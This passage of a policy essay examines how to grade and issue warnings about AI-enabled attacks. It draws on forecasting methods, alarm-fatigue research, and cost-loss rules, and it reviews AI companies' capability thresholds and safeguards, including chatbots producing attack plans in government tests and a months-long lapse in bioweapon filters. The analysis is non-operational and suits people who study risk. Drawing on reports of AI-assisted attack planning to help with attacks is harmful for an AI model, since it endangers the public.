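Researchers have begun to collect such cases. An article in Small Wars Journal draws on a database of plots and attacks in 2025 in which people used AI for planning, for example to learn about explosives or to create pictures of the planned attack. A piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That would also help forecasters, because companies would have more reason to look for the kinds of attack that are common enough to count.

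Tests of AI systems are an earlier but less direct indicator, since they measure only capability. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators asked.

Official reactions are easy to check. State of AI used an emergency NATO or United Nations debate as the test of its prediction, on the reasoning that institutions hold emergency sessions about what they consider security matters. But such a test partly measures politics, because a minor attack on a powerful country might lead to an emergency session when a worse attack on a poor country might not.

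### Grading forecasters against one another

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answer of another skilled group. Two groups work separately on the same question, such as the chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills a million people by 2050. Each person's score depends on how close they came to the other group's median. The organizers can calculate the scores within weeks instead of waiting until 2050.

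This can encourage honest effort because forecasters can't communicate with the other group. If they expect that group to study the evidence carefully, their best strategy is usually to do the same. The Delphi study couldn't have used the method within its own panel, because the experts saw one another's answers between rounds and could have copied the average.

The main weakness is that a good score shows only agreement between the groups. If both groups believe the risk is 20% when it is really 1%, forecasters who say 20% still get excellent scores. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is 2% but expects the other group to say 15% will score better by saying 15%.

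A forecaster's score therefore depends heavily on the choice of group. In the 2022 tournament, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity would look accurate when graded against the biorisk experts, but far too worried when graded against the superforecasters, whose median was 4%. Organizers can reduce the incentive to hide disagreement by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the group's answer, and scoring only the second. But then forecasters get no credit for the accuracy of their own estimates.

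### When prevention works

If a warning leads people to prevent an attack, the result looks the same as a false alarm, so the outcome usually can't show which it was. The Delphi experts' 12% forecast implies an 88% chance of no catastrophe by 2030, compared with 98% for a skeptic who puts the risk at 2%. Five quiet years would therefore shift the odds in the skeptic's favor by a factor of only 1.1.

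Foiled plots provide better evidence. Suppose officials claim that the chance of a successful attack is 20% a year without their countermeasures and 1% with them. If they are right, each decade should bring about two attempts that would succeed unless stopped. The chance of a decade with no such attempts would be only 11%, so ten years without a foiled plot would be fairly strong evidence against their claim, unless the countermeasures work by discouraging people from trying.

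A foiled plot is evidence of a prevented catastrophe only if the plotters had the means to cause one and the countermeasure stopped them. Counting plots isn't enough, because many plotters could never have succeeded. Most of the plotters in Mueller and Stewart's 50 cases were amateurs.

Similarly, an attack counts as a near miss only if a little more luck would have given the attackers what they wanted. The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo does poorly on this test, because the cult already had most of the advantages that luck could have given it. The case better fits Bergen's view, in his article for the Combating Terrorism Center, that such attacks are very difficult.

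The year 2000 computer problem shows how much easier these judgments are when people can run a test. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted blackouts, bank failures and worse. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Few serious failures occurred when the date arrived, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was a myth.

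Engineers could show that the faults were real by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired computer, then repeat the test after the repair. But countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious problems. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of these countries relied less on computers, and all of them could use software that others had already repaired. It still suggests that the predictions of widespread collapse were exaggerated, even though much of the repair work was necessary.

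AI researchers can test a model with its safeguards off and then on, as long as they keep the test away from real targets. This is similar to setting a computer's clock forward to check for Y2K failures. It would show whether the safeguards block dangerous help, but not how many people would have used that help to attack. Y2K testers didn't have to make such an estimate, since the failures didn't depend on anyone's intent. Comparing countries is also harder than it was for Y2K, because attackers can choose the one with the weakest defenses.

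The most useful record would include two forecasts, one with the countermeasures and one without, and the number of serious attempts expected in each case. The Delphi study includes both forecasts but not the expected number of attempts.

### A template for a gradable claim

In Harrison Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*, Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, warns that "AI-enabled attacks are probably round the corner." He worries that chatbots will spread violent extremist ideology. The table rewrites his warning as a claim that people could grade, as if he had repeated it at the start of 2027. It converts "probably" to 75%, following Kent's chart, and the other details are examples of what Hall would have to specify.

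| Part of the claim | Hall's words | Gradable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Attacks" | A terrorist attack in the United Kingdom |
| Damage | None | At least one death, not counting attackers |
| AI's contribution | "AI-enabled" | Without a chatbot's encouragement or help, the attack would probably not have happened |
| Horizon | "Round the corner" | January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2028 |
| Probability | "Probably" | 75% |
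| Conditions | None | None; the forecast allows for any new safeguards |
| Who decides | Nobody | Three terrorism researchers, named in advance, using court and inquiry findings published by the end of 2030 |
| Disputed cases | None | Each researcher gives a probability that the attack qualifies, and the average counts as a fraction of an event |
| Early indicator | None | Convictions for foiled plots in which a chatbot helped |

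A single death is far below a catastrophe, so Hall would need to give separate, lower probabilities for attacks that kill at least ten and at least 100 people. Otherwise a small attack would make the warning come true, and readers might take that as confirmation of a much larger danger.

At a constant hazard, a 75% chance of an attack over two years is a 50% chance each year. If 2027 passed without an attack, the forecast for 2028 should therefore be 50%. If 2028 were quiet too, the original 75% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.56, and an observer who had been undecided between Hall's 75% and a rival's 5% should have only 21% confidence in Hall's figure.

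## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A careful observer loses only some confidence in a forecaster when a year or two passes without the predicted incident. Officials who issue warnings worry that false alarms will make the public stop listening altogether, like the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf."

Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to warnings, which can develop because people lose trust after false alarms or stop paying attention when there are too many alarms to keep up with. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to signal a dam failure has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident quoted in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* says the siren would probably still give her a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether it was real because "I just don't trust it anymore." The siren still gets her attention, so her weaker response comes from lost trust.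 When it sounds, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that nobody else is coming.

If people stop listening because they lose trust, their response should depend on the share of warnings that prove false and on whether they notice the errors. They should lose trust mostly in the source that was wrong, and a correct warning should restore some of it. If they stop listening because they pay less attention, their response should depend on the number of alarms, even if every one is true. Alarms from one source should also make them slower to notice alarms from another.

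### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling the threat, and threatening them again. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), he reported that a cancelled threat weakened their fear of the next one. He also varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the shock, and tested whether explaining a false alarm restored credibility.

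Fear and action don't always go together, as the Carnation resident shows, so Breznitz also let volunteers protect themselves. In one design they had three minutes to act before the shock, with three successive warnings. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. An early warning may therefore lose much of its value if people have learned to wait for a second one.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* describes an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while cockpit alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students ignored some of the alarms, and tended to match their response rate to the share that were true. This works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss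 three-quarters of the real emergencies.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads, or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Some got advice from a computer that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing passed a threshold.

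With the threshold that made the most economic sense, the computer recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. With a lower threshold, it recommended salting 56 times, and 38 (68%) were false alarms. The students who got the extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, but the researchers said it was the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions (Society for Risk Analysis, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015).

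The experiment can't show whether students stopped trusting the warnings or stopped paying attention to them, because lowering the threshold increased both the share of false alarms and the number of warnings. The computer recommended salt on nearly all of the game's 60 nights, and students may have ignored the advice because it changed too rarely to give them much information.

Raising the threshold to a 40% chance of freezing cut false alarms further, and the computer recommended salting only 15 times. The students trusted the forecasts slightly more than at the best threshold but followed the advice less. Telling them the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

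### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide evidence from real danger. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, a share called the false-alarm ratio. Well-calibrated forecasters who warn at a 25% chance will raise three false alarms for every tornado, so a high ratio doesn't mean forecasters are incompetent.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries, after adjusting for the strength of each tornado and how much notice people had. But Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning, so something else about these places could explain part of the difference.

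Two later surveys asked people what they did and reached opposite conclusions. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone within about a month of 17 storms or warnings. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
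|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2008–2010 | July–August 2016 |
| Higher actual false-alarm ratio in the county | Less protective action | No clear effect |
| More tornado warnings in the county | Not tested | No clear effect |
| Belief that false alarms are more common | No clear effect | More protective action |

Trainor and colleagues found a large effect. They estimated that a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing. But they urged significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews covered at most 17 different ratios, which makes the result weaker than the number of interviews suggests.

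It is also unclear how false alarms could have reduced trust when people hardly noticed them. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. People who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer than other respondents did. Lim and colleagues' respondents also underestimated false alarms, putting them at 39% of warnings when the average in their counties was about 87%.

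People don't agree on what a false alarm is, either. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% described it as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning given without good cause, including a few who thought forecasters lied. An accurate storm warning can also look wrong to many of the people who heard it. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave about 10 meters high, but the damage on shore depended on the tide and the shape of the coast.

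Lim and colleagues had a larger sample, but the false alarm ratios in their counties were nearly all high. About 30% of respondents lived where every recent tornado warning had been false. If trust had already fallen as far as it would, the survey would have found no effect. They also found that people who thought false alarms were more common took more action, but acting may have caused the belief, because someone who took shelter for nothing is more likely to remember the false alarm.

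Respondents felt more relief after a false alarm than during a warning, by 1.6 points on a five-point scale, and their anger was no different. When asked how false alarms would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will do.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) treats it as established that when a hazard produces many false alarms, people become less likely to act early on warnings about it. The tornado evidence supports a weaker conclusion. False alarms probably do some harm, since the casualty study doesn't rely on people's memories. But most people don't keep count of false alarms, and many still respond when three-quarters of the warnings are false.

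Failing to warn people can also damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, which made people less willing to act on future warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters now issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, because they have raised their threshold for warnings without becoming more skillful.

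### Hospital alarms

The counties in Lim and colleagues' survey averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, or two or three a year, which is too few to overwhelm anyone's attention. Hospital monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or breathing crosses a limit, are a much better test of whether frequent alarms can do that.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Monitors sounded 5,070 alarms, about 24 an hour. Of the clinical alarms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. The more alarms requiring no action a patient's monitor had sounded in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm.

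This pattern fits both explanations. The nurses may have been overwhelmed, or they may have reasonably guessed that after 80 useless alarms from a monitor, the next would be useless too. The researchers also noted that workload could affect response times. Even so, the study measured what trained professionals did, and it suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from alarm fatigue.

### America's color-coded terrorism alerts

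In March 2002, six months after 9/11, the US government introduced a terrorism alert system with five levels of risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level started at yellow and never fell to blue or green. Officials raised it to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, then began to limit changes to particular places or industries. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended.

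People could learn from a color that officials were worried, but usually not where an attack might happen or what to do. Like Britain's threat levels, the colors had no expiry date, so there was never a point at which an alert could be shown to be wrong.

People did notice government terror warnings in the early years. In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings*, Robb Willer (2004) found that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly three points after each warning. This shows that warnings could affect opinion, but not that they left anyone better prepared. The rise also gave critics a reason to suspect political motives, which could damage trust even if every warning was sincere.

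In September 2009, a government-appointed task force reviewing the system reported that the public was indifferent to it at best and lacked confidence in it at worst. Indifference is what we would expect if people had stopped paying attention to a signal that barely changed for years, while lack of confidence is closer to a loss of trust. The task force's judgment isn't a measurement of attention or trust.

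In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced its color-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert is supposed to explain the threat, tell people what they can do and give an expiration date, which officials can extend.

An expiry date helps keep people's attention because old alerts don't pile up. But it may put trust at greater risk, since everyone can see when an alert has expired without an attack. By December 2015, the new system had avoided false alarms mostly because officials had never issued an alert under it. They then added a "bulletin" for general threats that did not meet the standard for an alert.

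### Repeated pandemic warnings

Opinions about pandemic warnings have been more common than measurements. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) describes how Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, changed his mind about the cry-wolf effect. He once thought it was weak, because people understand that a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a disaster without a warning. Three years later, writing about influenza pandemics, he saw it as a huge problem and expected the public to be very skeptical if officials declared another one.

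Few governments had prepared for COVID-19, despite years of pandemic warnings. That fits Sandman's later view, but governments may also have failed to prepare because preparation costs money now and may not help for decades. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare governments or people who had heard different numbers of failed warnings.

### How much of this applies to AI

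Studies of how households respond to tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to how people respond to warnings of catastrophic AI-enabled attacks. A tornado warning comes from one agency, covers about an hour or less, and calls for something simple, such as going to the basement. Warnings about AI come from companies, academics, officials and journalists, and often have no deadline. They are mostly calls for governments and businesses to spend money or pass laws.

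The lack of deadlines should slow the loss of trust, because there is no date by which a warning can be proved wrong. But it also keeps a cautious forecaster from earning trust by being right. If listeners can't check the record, they may rely on what they already think of the speaker, as people in the tornado survey seem to have done. This puts companies that sell both the technology and the defenses against it at a disadvantage.

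When many people give the same warning, listeners may also count one quiet year as many false alarms. Suppose a listener thinks a 30% forecast of an incident that year and a rival 3% forecast are equally likely to be right. One quiet year should lower their confidence in the 30% forecast only from 50% to about 42%, even if ten people made it. A listener who counts ten separate false alarms would lower it to under 4%. The August 2026 letter on AI and hacking had 116 signatories, so a careless listener could count one quiet year as 116 false alarms.

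Australian bushfires may be a closer parallel than tornadoes. Officials and journalists warn about them repeatedly, but a major disaster happens only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, surveyed people in fire-prone areas during the 2011–2012 season and found that fatigue had five parts: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, skepticism and helplessness. Her results implied that news stories over the winter might have tired people of the subject before the official warnings began. If AI warnings work the same way, people could stop listening to a careful forecaster because news coverage has tired them of the subject.

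Helplessness may matter more for warnings about AI than for warnings about fires. A homeowner can clear dry leaves from the roof, but most people can do little about an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid. Someone who ignores a warning because they feel helpless may still believe it, in which case a better forecasting record wouldn't make them act on it.

Successful prevention can also make people lose trust in warnings. In Mackie's version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy sees a real wolf every time, but the villagers' noise scares it away before they see it. The villagers mistake their successes for false alarms and stop coming. AI companies that block dangerous users face the same problem.

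*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tested how people respond to warnings about AI, in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms.

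That is some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention for AI risks. But the participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterward. A test of alarm fatigue would have to follow the same people for months and give some of them more warnings than others. It would also have to include warnings that predict an event by a specific date, and some participants would have to see that date pass without the event.

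## When to issue a warning and how to word it

A precaution can be worth taking even when an attack probably won't happen, so waiting to issue a warning until an attack seems likely would often be a mistake. Officials may want to wait because they fear alarm fatigue.

Meteorologists use a simple rule for such decisions. If acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L, people should act when the probability of the event, p, is high enough that

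p > C / L

Suppose a government could spend $50 million on emergency measures that would prevent an attack costing $10 billion. C/L is 0.5%, so a 1% risk justifies the spending. If the government acted on 100 warnings of a 1% risk, it would spend $5 billion and prevent, on average, one $10 billion attack. The other 99 warnings would be false alarms, and there is a 90% chance that the first ten would all be false.

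L is the loss that the measures would prevent, which may be less than the damage an attack would do. If the measures would prevent only a quarter of the damage, C/L would rise to 2%, and a 1% risk would no longer justify them.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is therefore $60/$600, or 10%. By this rule, the boy should call for help even if there is a 90% chance that no wolf is there, and the villagers stopped responding to him too soon.

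### An alarm that is usually wrong

The rule requires a probability, and even a good indicator of an attack may leave that probability low. Suppose the base rate of attacks is 0.3% a year. An indicator gives an alarm in 80% of the years with an attack and in 5% of the years without one. In 100,000 years there would be 300 attacks, 240 of them with an alarm, and 4,985 alarms in quiet years. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

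240 / (240 + 4,985) = 4.6%

The false-alarm ratio, the measure used for tornado warnings, would be 95.4%. The alarm is still informative, because the risk in a year with an alarm is 15 times the base rate, while the risk in a year without one is only 0.06%.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are right from 4.6% to 19%, while catching every attack would raise it only to 5.7%. For catastrophic attacks, though, nobody has enough cases to measure either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate well.

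A second alarm helps a great deal if it comes from an independent source, rather than from another agency repeating the same rumor. With the same error rates, two independent alarms together would mean a 44% chance of an attack.

The table combines these figures with the cost-loss rule. It assumes that each step would prevent a $10 billion loss.

| Cost of the step | Risk needed to justify it | When to take it |
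|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.05% | Even without an alarm |
| $200 million | 2% | After one alarm |
| $3 billion | 30% | After two independent alarms |

Steps that take little money or effort can therefore follow weak signals, but more demanding ones need stronger evidence. It also helps if people can undo a step, because they can stop putting money or effort into it once the alarm proves false. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to people who could wait for a better forecast. Whether they should wait depends on the benefit of acting now and how much the forecast is likely to improve. If a step is reversible, they can take it now and keep gathering evidence.

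A reversible decision can still be expensive. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Although Anthropic can resume releases whenever it likes, it can't recover the sales it loses during the pause.

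### Should forecasters wait until they are surer?

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, it might be better to warn less often than under the cost-loss rule. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who comply is t^λ, where t is the probability at which forecasters start to warn. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. Higher values mean people tolerate false alarms less.

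In one case, C/L was 1% and λ was about 0.2. Under the formula, about 40% of people would comply with warnings issued at a 1% risk, compared with 79% if forecasters waited for a 30% risk. Waiting for a 30% risk was the best policy and cut expected costs by more than half.

But that result depends on forecasters often being able to give high probabilities. When the event was rare and the audience intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%, because confident forecasts hardly ever came. Catastrophic attacks are an extreme case of this. Officials who waited for a 30% risk might never issue a warning, which would protect their credibility but help no one. The model illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't establish where to set the threshold, since Roulston and Smith assumed the compliance formula and note that the real relationship is poorly understood.

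### Safeguards against alarm fatigue

Warners can also try to reduce the damage from justified false alarms. The evidence for the methods below is uneven, and some rest on little more than common sense.

**A warning should give a probability and a time horizon.** Acting on a warning burdens some listeners more than others, so no single threshold suits them all. A hospital that can easily test its backup systems might act on a 1% risk, while a factory that would have to close might wait for 20%. A forecaster who says only "warning" has to guess how great the burden would be and how many false alarms listeners will tolerate. Giving a probability is the safeguard with the best experimental support, since the students in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game made better decisions when they knew the probability of freezing. The drawback for the forecaster is that anyone can check the forecast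 later.

**Warnings should report capabilities separately from predicted attacks.** If people hear "AI could help someone build a weapon" as "an attack is coming", the warning will look like a false alarm after a year without one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separately covers the threat, what the models can do, the protections and the overall risk. It says Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, but rates the overall risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible".

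In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now says that the risk in February was "low" rather than "very low". A number would have been more useful, because readers can't tell from these ratings whether the risk was twice as high as they had been told or 50 times as high.

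**Each alert level should be tied to an action.** When the United States raised its color-coded alert level, people learned that they should worry more, but usually not what to do. An agency using the cost-loss rule would start from the available steps, as in the table above, and add a level only if it would change what somebody does. But agreeing on the steps takes long negotiations, and a national scale can't fit every organization's costs.

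**Warnings should expire.** An official who wants to keep an alert going has to renew it and explain why. There is little evidence that this works, because American officials issued no alerts in the first four years after adopting expiry dates. Renewal can also become automatic, and a patient attacker could wait for an alert to end.

**A public review should follow when the deadline passes.** The reviewers would say whether the event happened, what probability the forecaster had given it, and what they would now forecast. AI companies already do something similar for their own plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal, set in February, of finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and reported finishing in October.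 The format is good, but the company graded itself, and it has far more control over its own projects than a forecaster has over what terrorists do.

**One body should be accountable for warnings.** If a single agency issues them, people can judge its record, and a year without an incident is less likely to look like many false alarms. People also don't have to choose between conflicting figures, such as those a United Nations official and the WHO gave in 2005 for deaths from pandemic influenza. But a single agency can be slow, wrong or under political pressure, with nobody to contradict it. It could reduce that danger by publishing dissenters' probabilities next to its own.

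**Agencies should keep a record of downgraded warnings.** Without one, the public hears a warning and then nothing more, and may assume that the officials were wrong. A record would show whether they lowered their risk estimate because of new evidence, because a countermeasure worked or because the period the warning covered had ended. It would also let outsiders check whether an agency ever lowers its estimates. The record might reveal intelligence sources, so officials would have to publish parts of it late or not at all.

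### Triggers agreed in advance

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, describes a warning he decided not to issue. In 2023 the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars within days.

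Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread from person to person. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and didn't alert the president. Because the check took far fewer resources than a response would have, it made sense to run it on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before responding.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that AI needs triggers like this one. He notes that Bill Gates had warned of AI crossing thresholds that year, including one for biological attacks. Panjabi thinks Gates was right but that nothing followed, because nobody had decided beforehand what crossing the line should set off. That October, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that leaves them largely free to decide when a risk is serious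 enough to act on. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with a response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous genetic sequence designed by AI, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
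| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

All three triggers are closer to an attack than a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question, which Panjabi deliberately left out. But they are harder to apply than his trigger for bird flu. "Substantially reduced" has no numerical threshold, and the results of the Active Site trial were consistent with both no benefit from AI and a large one. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the third trigger had been met.

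The second trigger may be undetectable until its response is in place, because without watermarks or tracing tools a supplier may have no way to know that AI designed a sequence. This is partly true of the first trigger too, since independent evaluators are most likely to find the evidence. It would be better to adopt both responses now, for monitoring, and pair the triggers with stronger ones.

### Company thresholds

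AI companies use capability thresholds as their own triggers for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review that found such thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies, and conditions for halting deployment in nine.

OpenAI's threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, such as automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A company can test the first directly, but to apply the second it also has to estimate how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

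Smaller harms can also add up to cross an expected-harm threshold, even without any risk of a single catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to the best models would add about $68 billion a year in damage from hacking, about 73% of it from common crimes such as phishing. They chose many of the inputs themselves and left out any benefit to defenders.

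A written threshold lets people check a company's precautions against a rule it published beforehand. Two models released in April 2026 illustrate this. In ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classified its model as high-risk under its existing policy and added safeguards. Anthropic withheld the stronger model from the public, but it had dropped its hacking category in February, so there was no threshold to check that decision against.

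### Is a precaution a forecast?

Companies often apply safeguards before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its high-risk threshold for biology, but treated the model as high-risk anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites an industry safety report that found several companies had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models could help novices make weapons.

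Such a precaution is not a forecast of an attack, because it has no probability or deadline. But outsiders can use the cost-loss rule to infer the minimum risk the company sees. If a company spends $20 million a year on safeguards to prevent a $10 billion loss, it should think the yearly risk is at least 0.2%, though it could also think the risk is 50%. Even the minimum is uncertain, since the company may be acting to protect its reputation or satisfy regulators.

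"We can't rule it out" may also reflect the limits of the tests more than the level of danger. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. When a model gets the highest score on every available test, the company has to find a harder test or assume the model has crossed the threshold. People who treat each such precaution as new evidence of danger will become too worried.

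Some threshold decisions contain a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts the threshold for AI research as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet it. Both statements can be true because the November 10 declaration is about future models. The declaration is a forecast of capability rather than misuse, and it could be graded if Anthropic added a date and a probability.

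A trigger based on a forecast gives a company time to prepare, which it may not have if the trigger requires proof. However, it is harder to verify whether a forecast-based trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

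### Complacency, gaming and fear of being graded

Publishing a probability of 0.3% could make people complacent. Roulston and Smith cite insurance research which found that people are often unwilling to protect themselves against unlikely disasters. The road-salting experiment doesn't rule this out, because the sensible threshold for salting was a 20% chance, which doesn't sound negligible. People issuing warnings can reduce the problem by also giving the size of the loss and the recommended step. "A 1% chance this year of losing $10 billion, which $50 million would prevent" is harder to dismiss than "a 1% chance". If a warning leaves out the probability, people may assume an attack is likely and lose trust when it doesn't come.

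In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. Publishing forecasts with and without the recommended action would make that clear and give people a reason to act.

Companies can game thresholds because the company that has to pay for the safeguards usually also chooses the test. It can choose an easy test, interpret a result generously or change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" a capable team. In April 2026 the company conceded that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. In May it reworded the threshold to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment,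 the company's models don't meet the new version.

Anthropic says the revised wording better tracks the danger the company had in mind. If many models passed the old threshold without creating that danger, the old wording was a poor trigger, even though replacing it looks like changing the rules partway through. Anthropic could test the new threshold fairly by announcing which results would cross it before testing the next model. The current policy doesn't do this, and Anthropic's stated reason is that AI is changing too fast to specify the deciding tests in detail.

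A company can also abandon the promised response. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own, since a pause might let less careful companies take the lead. That argument is serious, but outsiders can no longer predict the company's response from its threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which would address both problems if an outside body could run the tests and enforce the results.

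Finally, people who expect to be graded may stop giving forecasts, or use vague phrases like "a serious possibility". After the L'Aquila trial, a scientist could reasonably fear punishment for giving a low forecast before a disaster, and Allison was criticized for giving a high one. An agency could protect its staff by publishing a group forecast and taking institutional responsibility for it. It could also announce in advance that it will use a proper scoring rule to grade all of its warnings, not just the most embarrassing one. Because this protection would give individual analysts less reason to be careful, the agency should still score them privately and tell them how they did.
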